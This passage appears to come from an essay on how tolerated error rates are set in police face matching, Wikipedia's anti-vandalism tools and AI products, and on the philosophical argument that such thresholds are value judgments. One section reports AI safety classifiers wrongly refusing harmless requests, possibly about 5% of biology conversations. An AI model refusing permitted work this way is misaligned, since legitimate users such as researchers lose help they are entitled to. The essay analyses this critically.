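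A high threshold also affects racial groups unequally. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. Raising the threshold therefore protects innocent people from false matches, but also makes the police more likely to miss a Black suspect than a White or Asian one.

The laboratory points out that a false match harms somebody whose custody photograph is in the database, not the person in the searched picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity, so the harm depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory calculated that if searches at a threshold of 0.70 followed the mix of people arrested between 2020 and 2022, Black people would be about 25% of the closest false matches. They made up about 10% of those arrests, counting only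 the three ethnic groups in the test.

The laboratory treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This is a weak standard, because any system will meet it if the test is small enough. At a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, and the laboratory considered the differences too small to assess.

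Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in this test reduced the share of true matches found by only 7 percentage points, while the police lost three quarters of their possible matches. Most of the possible matches the police lost may have been wrong. Or the higher threshold may have discarded many true matches from poor pictures, since the volunteers' photographs were generally good and camera footage often isn't. The police would have to count confirmed matches at each threshold to find out which explanation is right. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the one in the test, which gives every search more chances of a false match.

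#### Who holds the setting

A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council, according to a later answer from Jones. The stated aim is to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office provides the system but issues no guidance on thresholds.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting if that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. The false match rate on pictures like the volunteers' would then be at least about 2.7% on average and 9.9% for Black women.

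The police forces that use the software had the most influence on the decision. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of it more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity.

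Local officials who oversee the police were harsher. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) complained that nobody had told the affected communities about failures known "for some time". There was no evidence of harm in any individual case, which they put down to luck.

The best argument for the looser setting is that two people check every match before the police act on it. They can reject a false match, but they cannot recover a true match the software never showed them. The strength of this argument depends on how well people can tell apart faces that the software picked from 19 million because they look similar, which is a hard version of the task. The laboratory tested only the software. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a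 false match.

Public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality, and people can sue them. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, took the Metropolitan Police to court after its live facial recognition cameras misidentified him and officers detained him for 30 minutes. Thompson knew about the error because officers stopped him in the street, but somebody whose photograph wrongly appears in a list of matches may never find out, and so can hardly object.

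The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors' findings, published in November 2026, cover 291,341 searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). That is about a year's worth at the usual rate. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, advises police to look for other evidence, have a second trained person confirm the match, and record these checks. The records would also let the police count how many leads were right at each threshold, a figure they lacked in 2024.

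#### Live cameras and the replacement software

Police are more open about the error rate they tolerate from live facial recognition cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations. The senior person responsible for the deployment decides what is acceptable. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office has adopted the National Physical Laboratory's recommended threshold of 0.64 for live matching, though forces may set a lower one.

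The 0.1% is a share of everyone who walks past, so it is a joint error rate. If 50,000 people pass the cameras and 50 of them set off false alerts, the force meets the guideline. If the cameras also find 25 wanted people, two thirds of the 75 alerts are wrong.

A force can also respond to bias by switching the system off. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

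Better software may make it much easier to choose a threshold for the national database. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's tests, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group across a wide range of thresholds. It may do worse on blurred footage, but much of the conflict between fairness and finding suspects seems to have come from the software the police were using.

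The government now plans a law on police use of facial recognition. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who will decide whether each use of the technology is acceptable.

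### Wikipedia's Automoderator

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, built Automoderator to undo edits that a model scores as very likely to be vandalism or otherwise bad. The community of each language edition decides whether to use the tool and how cautious it should be, and can see an estimated false positive rate when it chooses. If the score threshold is too low, the tool undoes good edits and may drive away the people who made them, but if it is too high, volunteers have to find and remove more of the vandalism themselves. Turkish Wikipedia was the first to switch it on, in 2024.

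The developers discussed these controls publicly in Wikimedia Phabricator's *How will communities configure Automoderator?*, which began in 2023. They proposed letting administrators choose a caution level or enter an exact number. A log-only mode would let a community see what the tool would have done before it undid anything. Every editor would be able to see the current setting and its change history.

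They also worried that a drastic change could make the tool useless or far too aggressive. They discussed safeguards such as fixed ranges, alerts to administrators, approval by a second user and, on larger wikis, a custom of seeking consensus before any change. One participant suggested that editors filter the list of recent changes by risk score to see which edits each setting would catch. This resembles the menu of error rates in the clinic, except that people would see actual edits instead of percentages. A Romanian Wikipedia editor reported that the community already had its own bot for undoing edits and very rarely changed the bot's settings.

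"The community" here means mostly administrators and regular editors. A newcomer whose first edit disappears has the same formal right to join the discussion but probably doesn't know the discussion exists. However, anyone, including a newcomer, can easily restore an edit that the tool has undone.

#### Thresholds in ORES

ORES, a service that the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015, scored Wikipedia edits and let the people who built tools with the scores choose the threshold. As Halfaker and Geiger describe in *ORES* (2020), tool builders could query the service for the threshold that would achieve a given accuracy or catch a given share of the damaging edits.

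On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which automatically undid any edit that scored above a threshold. The volunteer set the threshold far too low, so the bot undid many good edits. Confused editors complained to the ORES team, which at first did not know what they meant. The bot was then stopped, and Spanish editors began to review a random sample of 1,000 of its decisions.

One volunteer thus imposed a bad threshold on a whole community. But the bot's decisions were public, so editors could trace the problem and check a sample without anyone's permission, whereas a person whose face appears in a police search can do neither.

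### AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic decide how cautious their own systems are in at least three areas: guessing a user's age, blocking dangerous requests, and abstaining when an answer is uncertain. Both companies explain their reasons in some detail but publish few of the numbers.

#### Age prediction

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user is under 18, and began rolling this out widely in January 2026. The model uses signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT gives the user the under-18 experience, which restricts sensitive content. OpenAI says it does this because it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. It accepts that some adults will lose access to sensitive content until they prove their age, for example with a selfie.

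These announcements don't disclose how sure the model has to be or how often it is wrong. Defaulting to the under-18 experience restricts more adults but treats fewer teenagers as adults. Without the error rate for each group, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many restricted adults the company accepts for each teenager it protects. Complaints won't reveal this either, because restricted adults have reason to complain and teenagers with adult access don't. If OpenAI adjusted the threshold in response to complaints alone, it would keep loosening it.

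Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. In December 2025 it described classifiers that flag users who say they are under 18. The company reviews the flagged accounts and disables those it confirms belong to minors. Anthropic's system therefore defers to a review, whereas OpenAI's applies an automatic default. Anthropic's approach probably misclassifies fewer adults, but it misses teenagers who never mention their age. The company said it was developing a classifier for subtler signs.

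#### Wrongful refusals

Anthropic has published more about its safety classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. An early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05%. Some of those refusals will have been right, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower.

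These rates are low, but they are averages over all traffic, including requests for recipes or spreadsheet help that hardly ever come near the classifier's threshold. If 1% of conversations are about biology and all the refusals fall among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology conversations are refused, and biologists may find the system unreliable for their work. Anthropic recognised this problem when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and set up exemptions for trusted users with legitimate scientific needs. An outsider would need the refusal rate among such users to judge how well the exemptions work.

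The rate also doesn't show why 0.05% is acceptable and 0.38% is not, or whether Anthropic would accept 1% if that blocked more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it uses classifiers to prevent catastrophic misuse, and limits refusals because refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful. Neither reason determines how many harmless requests the company is willing to refuse in order to prevent misuse.

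#### Training models to say they don't know

Developers may have no threshold to disclose for factual questions, because the model learns when to abstain during training. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking is compatible with almost any relative weighting of these outcomes, so a model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 99% and one that abstains only below 10% could both follow it.

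OpenAI has shown what a change in this behaviour can achieve. In a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer right ones. Hardly anyone would object to this exchange, however much or little they mind wrong answers. But more than half the answers it gave were still wrong, and the figures do not show why OpenAI did not make it abstain more often.

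Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and convey no more or less confidence than it has. It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. These instructions leave the balance between errors and abstentions to training. Users of either company's models can state their own tolerance for errors in a prompt, but in the experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, models mostly did not follow such instructions.

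### What moved the thresholds

| | UK police database | Automoderator | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | A chief constable, for all forces | Each language community | The company |
| Stated reason | Finding true matches while limiting bias | Letting each community choose the behaviour it wants | Safety, with few needless restrictions |
| Whose views counted | Police forces | Editors who take part | Mainly the company's own staff, as far as the documents show |
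| What outsiders can see | Error rates by group, but not the current threshold | The setting, its history and an estimated false positive rate | Some average rates |
| How to object | Courts, regulators and equality law | Restore the edit or propose another setting | Prove one's age, or complain to the company |

No study has compared these thresholds against a common measure of harm, so we can't conclude that Wikipedia's are the best, and PatruBOT shows that a community can end up with a bad one. Wikipedia's problem is also easier. Somebody can restore a wrongly undone edit in seconds, so a community can try a setting and change it if people object. Experimenting is riskier for a police force, which may send officers to an innocent person's door.

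A vote would not obviously improve the police threshold either. People with custody photographs would have good reason to want a high threshold, while victims of crime might prefer a low one, and the first group is much easier to outvote. A specialist who has to consider both groups may do better, provided somebody can check the decision. The public can only partly check the police decision. It can read detailed error rates for six groups, which is more than the AI laboratories publish, but cannot find out which row of the table applies.

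In all three cases, the pressure to change a threshold came from people who could see the errors it caused. Police forces noticed the missing leads and had the threshold lowered within weeks. Spanish editors noticed that their edits were missing, and the bot stopped. Anthropic could count refusals in its own traffic and reduced them. People who had wrongly appeared in police searches did not apply this pressure, because most had no way of knowing they had appeared. Only a laboratory test revealed the errors that affected them, and even then the police went back to the old setting.

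## Whether setting the rate is a value judgment

Choosing a threshold would be a technical job that an engineer could do for everybody if police forces, Wikipedia editors and AI companies could set their thresholds from better measurements alone. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about the closely related question of whether a scientist can decide that the evidence for a claim is strong enough without also judging how bad it would be to be wrong.

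### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in 1953. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, recount his example that people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since the seriousness of a mistake is partly an ethical question, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

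Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) rejects the argument but describes her main example, in which toxicologists test whether dioxin causes cancer in animals. A lenient statistical standard produces more false alarms, which lead to needless and expensive regulation, while a strict one misses more real effects, so people may fall ill.

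Douglas pointed out that the same trade-off arises earlier in the research, for instance when someone has to classify an unclear sample as malignant or not. In a 2009 book she argued that scientists have a moral responsibility to consider the foreseeable consequences of such errors. She also argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but are not a reason to believe the conclusion. For example, a chemical company's wish that dioxin were harmless is not evidence that it is.

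### The argument applied to the clinic

For a system that may abstain or defer, the argument has three premises:

1. Deployment requires a point at which the system acts on an uncertain output.
2. The evidence does not fix that point.
3. Moving the point trades one harm against another, often between different people.

If all three are true, fixing the point is a value judgment.

#### The system has to act on uncertain outputs

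The clinic can't avoid having a threshold, because any draft might be wrong and the assistant either sends it or doesn't. If the clinic sets no threshold, the assistant sends every draft, which amounts to a threshold of zero.

This premise is easier to defend for the clinic than for science. In 1960 Isaac Levi objected to Rudner that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç develop the objection, arguing that scientists who publish a result with its uncertainties have made a statement, while officials who base a policy on it make a separate decision, in which they should consider the stakes. Rudner's argument may therefore not apply to much of science, but it still applies to the clinic, because its assistant sends advice that a patient may follow the same evening.

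#### The evidence leaves the point open

The clinic's menu of thresholds lists how many wrong replies and deferrals to expect at each setting. A million more labelled messages would make these estimates more precise but would not show which setting is best.

Evidence can still rule some options out. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, explains this with a standard chart that plots the share of real cases a classifier catches against its rate of false alarms. A classifier that catches more cases and raises fewer false alarms than another is better, however serious each kind of error is. If it catches more cases but also raises more false alarms, the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. Similarly, the clinic can prefer a confidence score that gives both fewer wrong replies and fewer deferrals without making an ethical judgment.

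Sometimes the evidence almost determines which error rate to choose. In the earlier example, 70% of drafts had a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest had a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks a wrong reply is between about 3.3 and 100 times as bad as a deferral would send only the drafts with a 1% chance of being wrong.

Thresholds can also differ widely because the facts differ, so two clinics with different thresholds may still agree about how bad each error is. Kaivanto and Steel took a 1971 estimate that a false alarm for tuberculosis is one four-hundredth as bad as a missed case, and applied it to a test of modest accuracy in three places. The best threshold gave a false alarm rate of 1.6% in the United States, 10% in Romania and 78% in Lusaka province in Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common as in the United States.

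In all these cases, though, the evidence leads to a threshold only when somebody also judges, at least roughly, how bad the different outcomes would be. A clinic that didn't mind wrong replies at all, for example, would send every draft.

#### Moving the point trades one harm against another

When the clinic lowers its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, the assistant sends 1,600 more replies a month. About 250 patients get a wrong reply instead of hearing from the nurse, and about 1,350 get a right one sooner. People already in the nurse's queue wait less. Judging whether this is an improvement requires deciding how much a wrong reply matters compared with a wait.

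The premise would hold even if the same person bore both harms. A patient who set the threshold for their own messages would still have to weigh errors against delays. When the clinic sets one threshold for everybody, its choice is harder to justify because it weighs these harms on behalf of 250 people who are worse off as a result.

#### What follows

All three premises hold for the clinic, but an engineer might still set the rate at 0.10 without judging anything, simply because a tutorial used that value. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, borrows a distinction between reasons that motivate a choice and reasons that would justify it. The engineer's motive was convenience, which cannot justify giving a tenth of patients wrong replies. Kaivanto and Steel similarly define the values implicit in a threshold as those that would support it, whether or not anybody held them. The argument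 therefore shows that only a judgment about harms can justify a tolerated error rate, not that everyone who sets a rate has made such a judgment.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Karaca recounts Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor deciding whether to give it to a child should demand much more certainty than a veterinarian deciding whether to give it to a monkey, so a scientist who gave both the same verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would fail one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can weigh the consequences of a wrong decision in their own case.

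Philosophers usually read Jeffrey this way, but he was less sure. As Sterkenburg notes, Jeffrey wrote that the view that scientists only supply probabilities would have "great difficulties".

*Conformal Risk Control* applies the same reply to software by making α "user-specified." The developers of a calibration library can't know whether somebody will use it for medical advice or film recommendations, so they let the user enter the number. This is sensible, and much better than fixing α at 5% for everybody. But whoever enters α still makes a value judgment, just as Jeffrey accepted that the doctor and the veterinarian do.

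The two cases also differ in an important way, because Jeffrey's doctor gets a probability and can weigh it afresh for every child, while the clinic's medical director enters one α that sets the threshold for every patient, frail or healthy. The library's developers leave the choice of α to their users, but the clinic then decides for its patients, much as Jeffrey thought scientists should not decide for doctors and veterinarians.

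### What others settle before the user chooses

Jeffrey's division of labour also requires that what the user receives contain no value judgments. But by the time the medical director enters 0.05, other people have already chosen the loss, the labels, the calibration data and the confidence score.

Suppose some of the assistant's replies are harmful only because they leave out a warning. The vendor's labelling guide has to count these replies as right or wrong. Here are invented results for the 999 calibration messages:

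| | Omissions count as right | Omissions count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at threshold 0.70 | 49 | 79 |
| Errors at threshold 0.80 | 24 | 44 |
| Threshold on the clinic's menu for α = 5% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Messages to the nurse per month | 2,400 | 4,000 |

Whoever wrote the labelling guide has moved 1,600 messages a month. The director could have done the same by halving α, but would probably have considered that decision more carefully.

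A confidence score can give some patients less protection than others without anybody intending it. Suppose that drafts scoring 0.70 are wrong 10% of the time for most patients but 30% of the time for those writing in a second language. By Chow's rule, sending such drafts makes sense only if a wrong reply is at most 10 times as bad as a deferral for most patients, and at most 3.3 times as bad for the second group. A single threshold of 0.70 therefore gives a wrong reply a third as much weight for the second group. Kaivanto and Steel make the same point about tuberculosis, which can be 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. Doctors who use the general population's threshold when testing prisoners can be seen as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

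Value judgments can enter even earlier, while developers are building the model. Karaca uses the example of a bank that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The model can reject a good customer or accept a bad one, and developers can give these errors different weights during training. The training algorithm then minimises the total weighted error, so different relative weights produce different models from the same data. If the bank later entered a new α, it would move the cut-off along the model's score but not change how the model ranks applicants.

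Karaca concludes that developers have to make social value judgments, and advises them to use the intended users' attitude to risk. This advice is incomplete, because the user in his example is the bank, but a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns down is also harmed. The vendor of the clinic's assistant has the same problem, because its customer is the clinic, not the patient.

Justin Biddle has traced such choices through the development of systems that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. In Sterkenburg's summary, the choices range from framing the problem and selecting the data to deciding how much to disclose. One is the choice of a fairness standard. Critics of COMPAS, one such system, showed that its rates of false positives and false negatives differed between groups. Others found that people with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their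 group. Researchers then proved that, except in trivial cases, no system can meet both standards of fairness. Developers must therefore give something up, and the proof does not establish which standard they should keep.

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown raised a similar problem in 2017 about scientists who advise on climate policy and want to leave the value choices to policymakers. The scientists make a long series of choices that shape the policy options, and they cannot pass all of those choices on. The clinic's director is in much the same position as the policymaker, because the director enters a single number after others have made the earlier choices.

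### Assumptions that are not value judgments

Not every choice in building the assistant is a value judgment, though Johnson comes close to saying so in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. She argues that even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit could not build a value-free algorithm. Any set of data is compatible with many conclusions, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that the data do not supply. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate the assumptions that serve truth from those that serve social ends. She also argues from inductive risk. As Sterkenburg reports, she points out that people would accept a less accurate detector of human shapes for switching on an office light than for steering a car.

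Sterkenburg argues that social values do not automatically decide what the evidence leaves open. One of his examples is a 1989 program that read handwritten digits in postal codes. Its designers assumed that a feature useful for recognising a digit in one part of the image would also be useful elsewhere. The data did not require this assumption, but the designers made it because they believed it was true of handwriting. Even if such beliefs have no ultimate justification, social values cannot supply one, because a preference about society cannot make a prediction about handwriting reliable.

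He nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what designers do. The designers of the digit reader trained it to minimise the average squared error rather than the number of misread digits, because the training method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly. This was a practical choice that the evidence did not require. Sterkenburg expects designers always to make some choices like this alongside those that aim at truth. He leaves open whether practical convenience belongs with social and ethical values, and does not discuss the argument from inductive risk.

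His distinction helps sort the clinic's choices. The assumption that next month's messages will resemble last month's is a belief the clinic can test. A vendor may choose a calibration library because it is easy to install. The tolerated error rate differs from both, because no fact about messages could make 5% true or false, and a convenient number may be harmful. The case for calling α a value judgment therefore depends only on the trade between harms, not on whether all machine learning is full of values.

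Johnson also considers a fallback position in which the algorithm only updates probabilities on a fixed body of evidence and people do everything else. She allows that this might be value-free, but argues that it would make such programs "extremely limited" in use. If the clinic's assistant only attached a probability to each draft, it would need no threshold, but it would never reply to a patient itself.

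### The case for a neutral engineer

MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, gives the best defence of keeping values out of the technical work. He argues that analysts should estimate risks as accurately as they can, and that values should enter openly afterwards, when somebody compares the options. He would call it ludicrous to claim that decisions about risk can be free of values.

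The clinic example shows the danger of mixing the two. Suppose the engineer worries about patients and quietly counts omissions as wrong. The director has the same worry and, unaware of the engineer's choice, has already lowered α from 8% to 5%. The nurse now gets extra messages for both reasons, and nobody has decided that this much caution is worth the longer queue. If the engineer had disclosed how omissions were labeled, the director could have allowed for it.

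An analyst also may not know which error is the cautious one. In MacGillivray's example of flooding, the harm done by overestimating the risk depends on whether the government responds by resettling people or by improving its evacuation plans. Likewise, the engineer can't tell whether a stricter threshold protects patients without knowing whether the clinic will hire a second nurse or let the queue grow. MacGillivray adds that advocates of Rudner's argument often treat excessive regulation only as an expense for industry. Engineers make a similar mistake when they assign deferral a loss of zero.

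In reply to the objection that analysts can't avoid choices about labels and models, MacGillivray says they can make each choice in several ways and show how the results change. The engineer, for example, could give the director both columns of the table on omissions. Where official rules fix such choices, MacGillivray accepts that the moral question belongs to the institution that wrote the rules, which for the clinic may be the vendor.

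#### The limits of neutrality

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that formal methods can't account for every choice. An analyst who compares several models still has to decide which ones to include and how many. If the clinic's engineer faced ten choices with two reasonable answers each, there would be 1,024 versions of the calibration table. Somebody would have to pick the few that the director sees, and might leave out the one that matters.

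They also argue that making a statement about risk carries inductive risk, because the statement can be wrong. In learn-then-test, the failure probability δ quantifies this risk. With the clinic's calibration results and a selective limit of 5%, fixed-sequence testing certifies a threshold of 0.85 at δ = 0.10 but only 0.90 at δ = 0.01. So even an engineer who only reports which thresholds are "safe" has already decided how sure to be.

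MacGillivray would answer that analysts can include their uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. The engineer could then report an expected error rate for each threshold, without any δ. To do this, the engineer would have to assume how likely different error rates were before the data came in. That assumption makes little difference with 760 answered messages, but could matter for a group with only 76.

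MacGillivray is right about the large choices. The engineer can and should hand over α, δ, the loss and the treatment of omissions instead of quietly applying a personal view. Hicks and colleagues are right that some choices will remain. To check whether one of these matters, the engineer can rerun the calibration with the other reasonable answer. The engineer can settle the choice if the threshold barely moves, but the director should know if the new threshold changes how a thousand messages are handled.

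Hicks and colleagues compare the difficulty of doing this with informed consent in medical research. Researchers often can't explain every implication of a study to participants, but nobody concludes that consent doesn't matter. Universities and governments responded by creating training, guidelines and review boards. The engineer can make the remaining judgments using the values of the people affected, or of their representatives, instead of the engineer's own.

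### Which values may set a threshold

Another objection is that once values may set a threshold, nothing limits which values may set it or how far they may move it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç direct this at Douglas, who lets values decide how much evidence is enough but not what the evidence shows. They reply that people can still reach any conclusion they like by making the standard lenient enough for weak data to support almost any claim, or strict enough to dismiss overwhelming evidence. They argue that Douglas therefore needs a rule for how far values may go, but that a rule based on what helps people find the truth would make science value-free again, and a rule based on anything else wouldn't stop wishful thinking.

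This is a serious problem for deciding what to believe, but much less of one for setting α. Suppose a vendor that wants more sales sets α at 40%. The guarantee is then that the error rate is at most 40%, which can be true. The vendor's values have changed what it tolerates but not the facts about the assistant. Anyone who thinks 40% is too high can see the number and object.

The objection has more force against the choices behind α. If the vendor labels doubtful replies as right until the assistant passes a 5% limit, the vendor's interests have changed what looks like a measurement, and the clinic will believe something false. A reasonable rule is that people may use their values to decide which errors to count and how many to tolerate, provided that someone else applying the same stated definitions to the same replies would get about the same error rate. Karaca supports part of this rule,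 arguing that values should play no role in measuring how well a model's predictions match the labels, even though they help determine whether the match is good enough.

The rule can expose a dishonestly stated rate of 5%, but it can't show that an honestly stated rate of 40% is too high. Uygun Tunç and Tunç observe that scientific disagreements tend to fade as evidence accumulates, while disagreements about social values may not. This is probably true of disagreements about α as well. Scientists can wait for more evidence, but the clinic can't postpone its decision in the same way. If it sends every message to the nurse until everybody agrees, it has chosen the strictest threshold, and patients will face delays.

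Their paper also argues that no social value can explain why a standard should be 0.0899 and not 0.0901. The same applies in the clinic, where no judgment about harm favours an α of 5% over one of 5.1%. Such judgments narrow the choice to a range, and people pick the exact value within it for some other reason, often a liking for round numbers. This does little harm when every value in the range leads to the same threshold.

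### Whether deriving α from costs removes the judgment

Calculating the tolerated error rate with Chow's rule still requires a value judgment, because the operator must first decide how bad an error is compared with abstaining or deferring.

The tuberculosis figure of one four-hundredth depends on a decision about which values to count, though the ratio alone doesn't show this. According to Kaivanto and Steel, it came from asking physicians how much they valued correct diagnoses and minded errors. The questions covered the value to the patient and to society, but also the doctor's self-esteem, reputation and professional fee.

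Another of their examples, a 1991 study of lead poisoning, separates medical costs from indirect ones. The indirect costs represent lost human capital, roughly a person's capacity to work and earn:

| Result of the test | Medical costs | Medical and indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning found | $1,463 | $4,361 |
| Poisoning missed | $63 | $6,159 |
| False alarm | $168 | $168 |
| Correct all-clear | $63 | $63 |

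When both medical costs and lost earnings are counted, missing a case costs $1,798 more than finding it, and a false alarm costs $105 more than a correct all-clear, so a missed case is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. With medical costs alone, missing a case saves $1,400 because nobody pays for treatment, and the cheapest policy is to diagnose nobody. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the threshold changes completely because of a decision about whether to count a patient's lost earning capacity. Neither calculation includes pain, and measuring harm by lost earnings gives less weight to people who earn little.

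It is still worthwhile to make the value judgment when setting the costs rather than when setting α, because most people can say more about whether lost earnings should count than about whether α should be 5% or 8%. Stating the costs can also show that a director has set α too high by their own values, as in the earlier comparison of 0.70 with 0.80.

Kaivanto and Steel suggest working backward from a threshold to find whose costs it fits, such as the patient's, the doctor's, the hospital's or the insurer's. In the clinic, a wrong reply costs £200 and a deferral £20 when everybody's losses count, so 0.80 is better than 0.70. Suppose the clinic bears only £80 of the cost of a wrong reply and £15 of the cost of a deferral, and patients bear the rest. A wrong reply then costs the clinic only 5.3 times as much as a deferral, and 0.70 is the cheaper setting for its own budget.

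## Conventional values and the charge that nobody examined them

An engineer who must set a tolerated error rate on a short deadline will probably choose 5% or 10% because everybody uses those numbers. The 5% comes from statistics, where it serves a different purpose from limiting wrong replies to patients.

### Where 5% and 10% come from

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out the theory behind most modern statistical tests. A test can reject a hypothesis that is true or fail to reject one that is false. With a fixed amount of data, making one error less often means making the other more often. Neyman and Pearson compared this to a court's problem, where whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that the balance between them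 "must be left to the investigator".

In a 1925 handbook for researchers, Ronald Fisher called it convenient to treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than about 5% of the time. He later wrote that no scientist uses the same level in all circumstances, but textbooks and journals made 5% the standard.

In learn-then-test, Fisher's 5% corresponds to the failure probability, δ, not to the tolerated error rate, α, which determines which thresholds count as unsafe. Statisticians also write their significance level as α, so people easily confuse the two. A clinic that tolerates 5% wrong replies because scientists use 5% is using a standard of evidence as an error rate, and it accepts as many as 250 wrong replies for every 5,000 it sends.

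Angelopoulos and colleagues give 10% as a representative δ, which illustrates the method but does not justify using that value. For the clinic as a whole, the choice between 5% and 10% happens not to matter, because fixed-sequence testing certifies a threshold of 0.85 with either.

The other error, rejecting a safe threshold, is easier to overlook because δ does not limit it. In the earlier example of a group with 76 answered messages and a 5% limit, a single wrong reply is enough to fail a threshold. A safe threshold with a true error rate of 2% therefore fails about four times in five, while an unsafe one with a true rate of 10% passes about once in 3,000 tries.

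A rule that allowed three wrong replies would reject the safe threshold 7% of the time and pass the unsafe one 5% of the time. It would also pass a threshold with a true rate of 6% about a third of the time, which breaks the guarantee but would make little difference to patients. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is for this group to keep waiting for the nurse. A clinic that uses 10% out of habit gets the strict rule without having considered how bad that wait is.

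### Demands for a reason

In 2018 a group led by Daniel Benjamin proposed lowering the significance threshold for new discoveries from 5% to 0.5%. Daniël Lakens and many co-authors replied that no single threshold suits every study. They asked researchers to choose one when designing a study, and to report and justify it along with their other choices.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat worked out how an error rate could be justified for drug trials. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. They weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of withholding an effective one, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the best rate was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%. By this calculation, the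 conventional rate is too strict for pancreatic cancer by a factor of about ten, and too lenient for prostate cancer by a factor of up to about two.

Somebody still has to weigh a side effect against a lost year of life. A more lenient standard might also draw weaker drugs into trials, which would lower the best rate. But critics can dispute each of these points separately, and they have much less to dispute when the only reason for 2.5% is that everyone uses it.

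### Limits in recent papers on abstention

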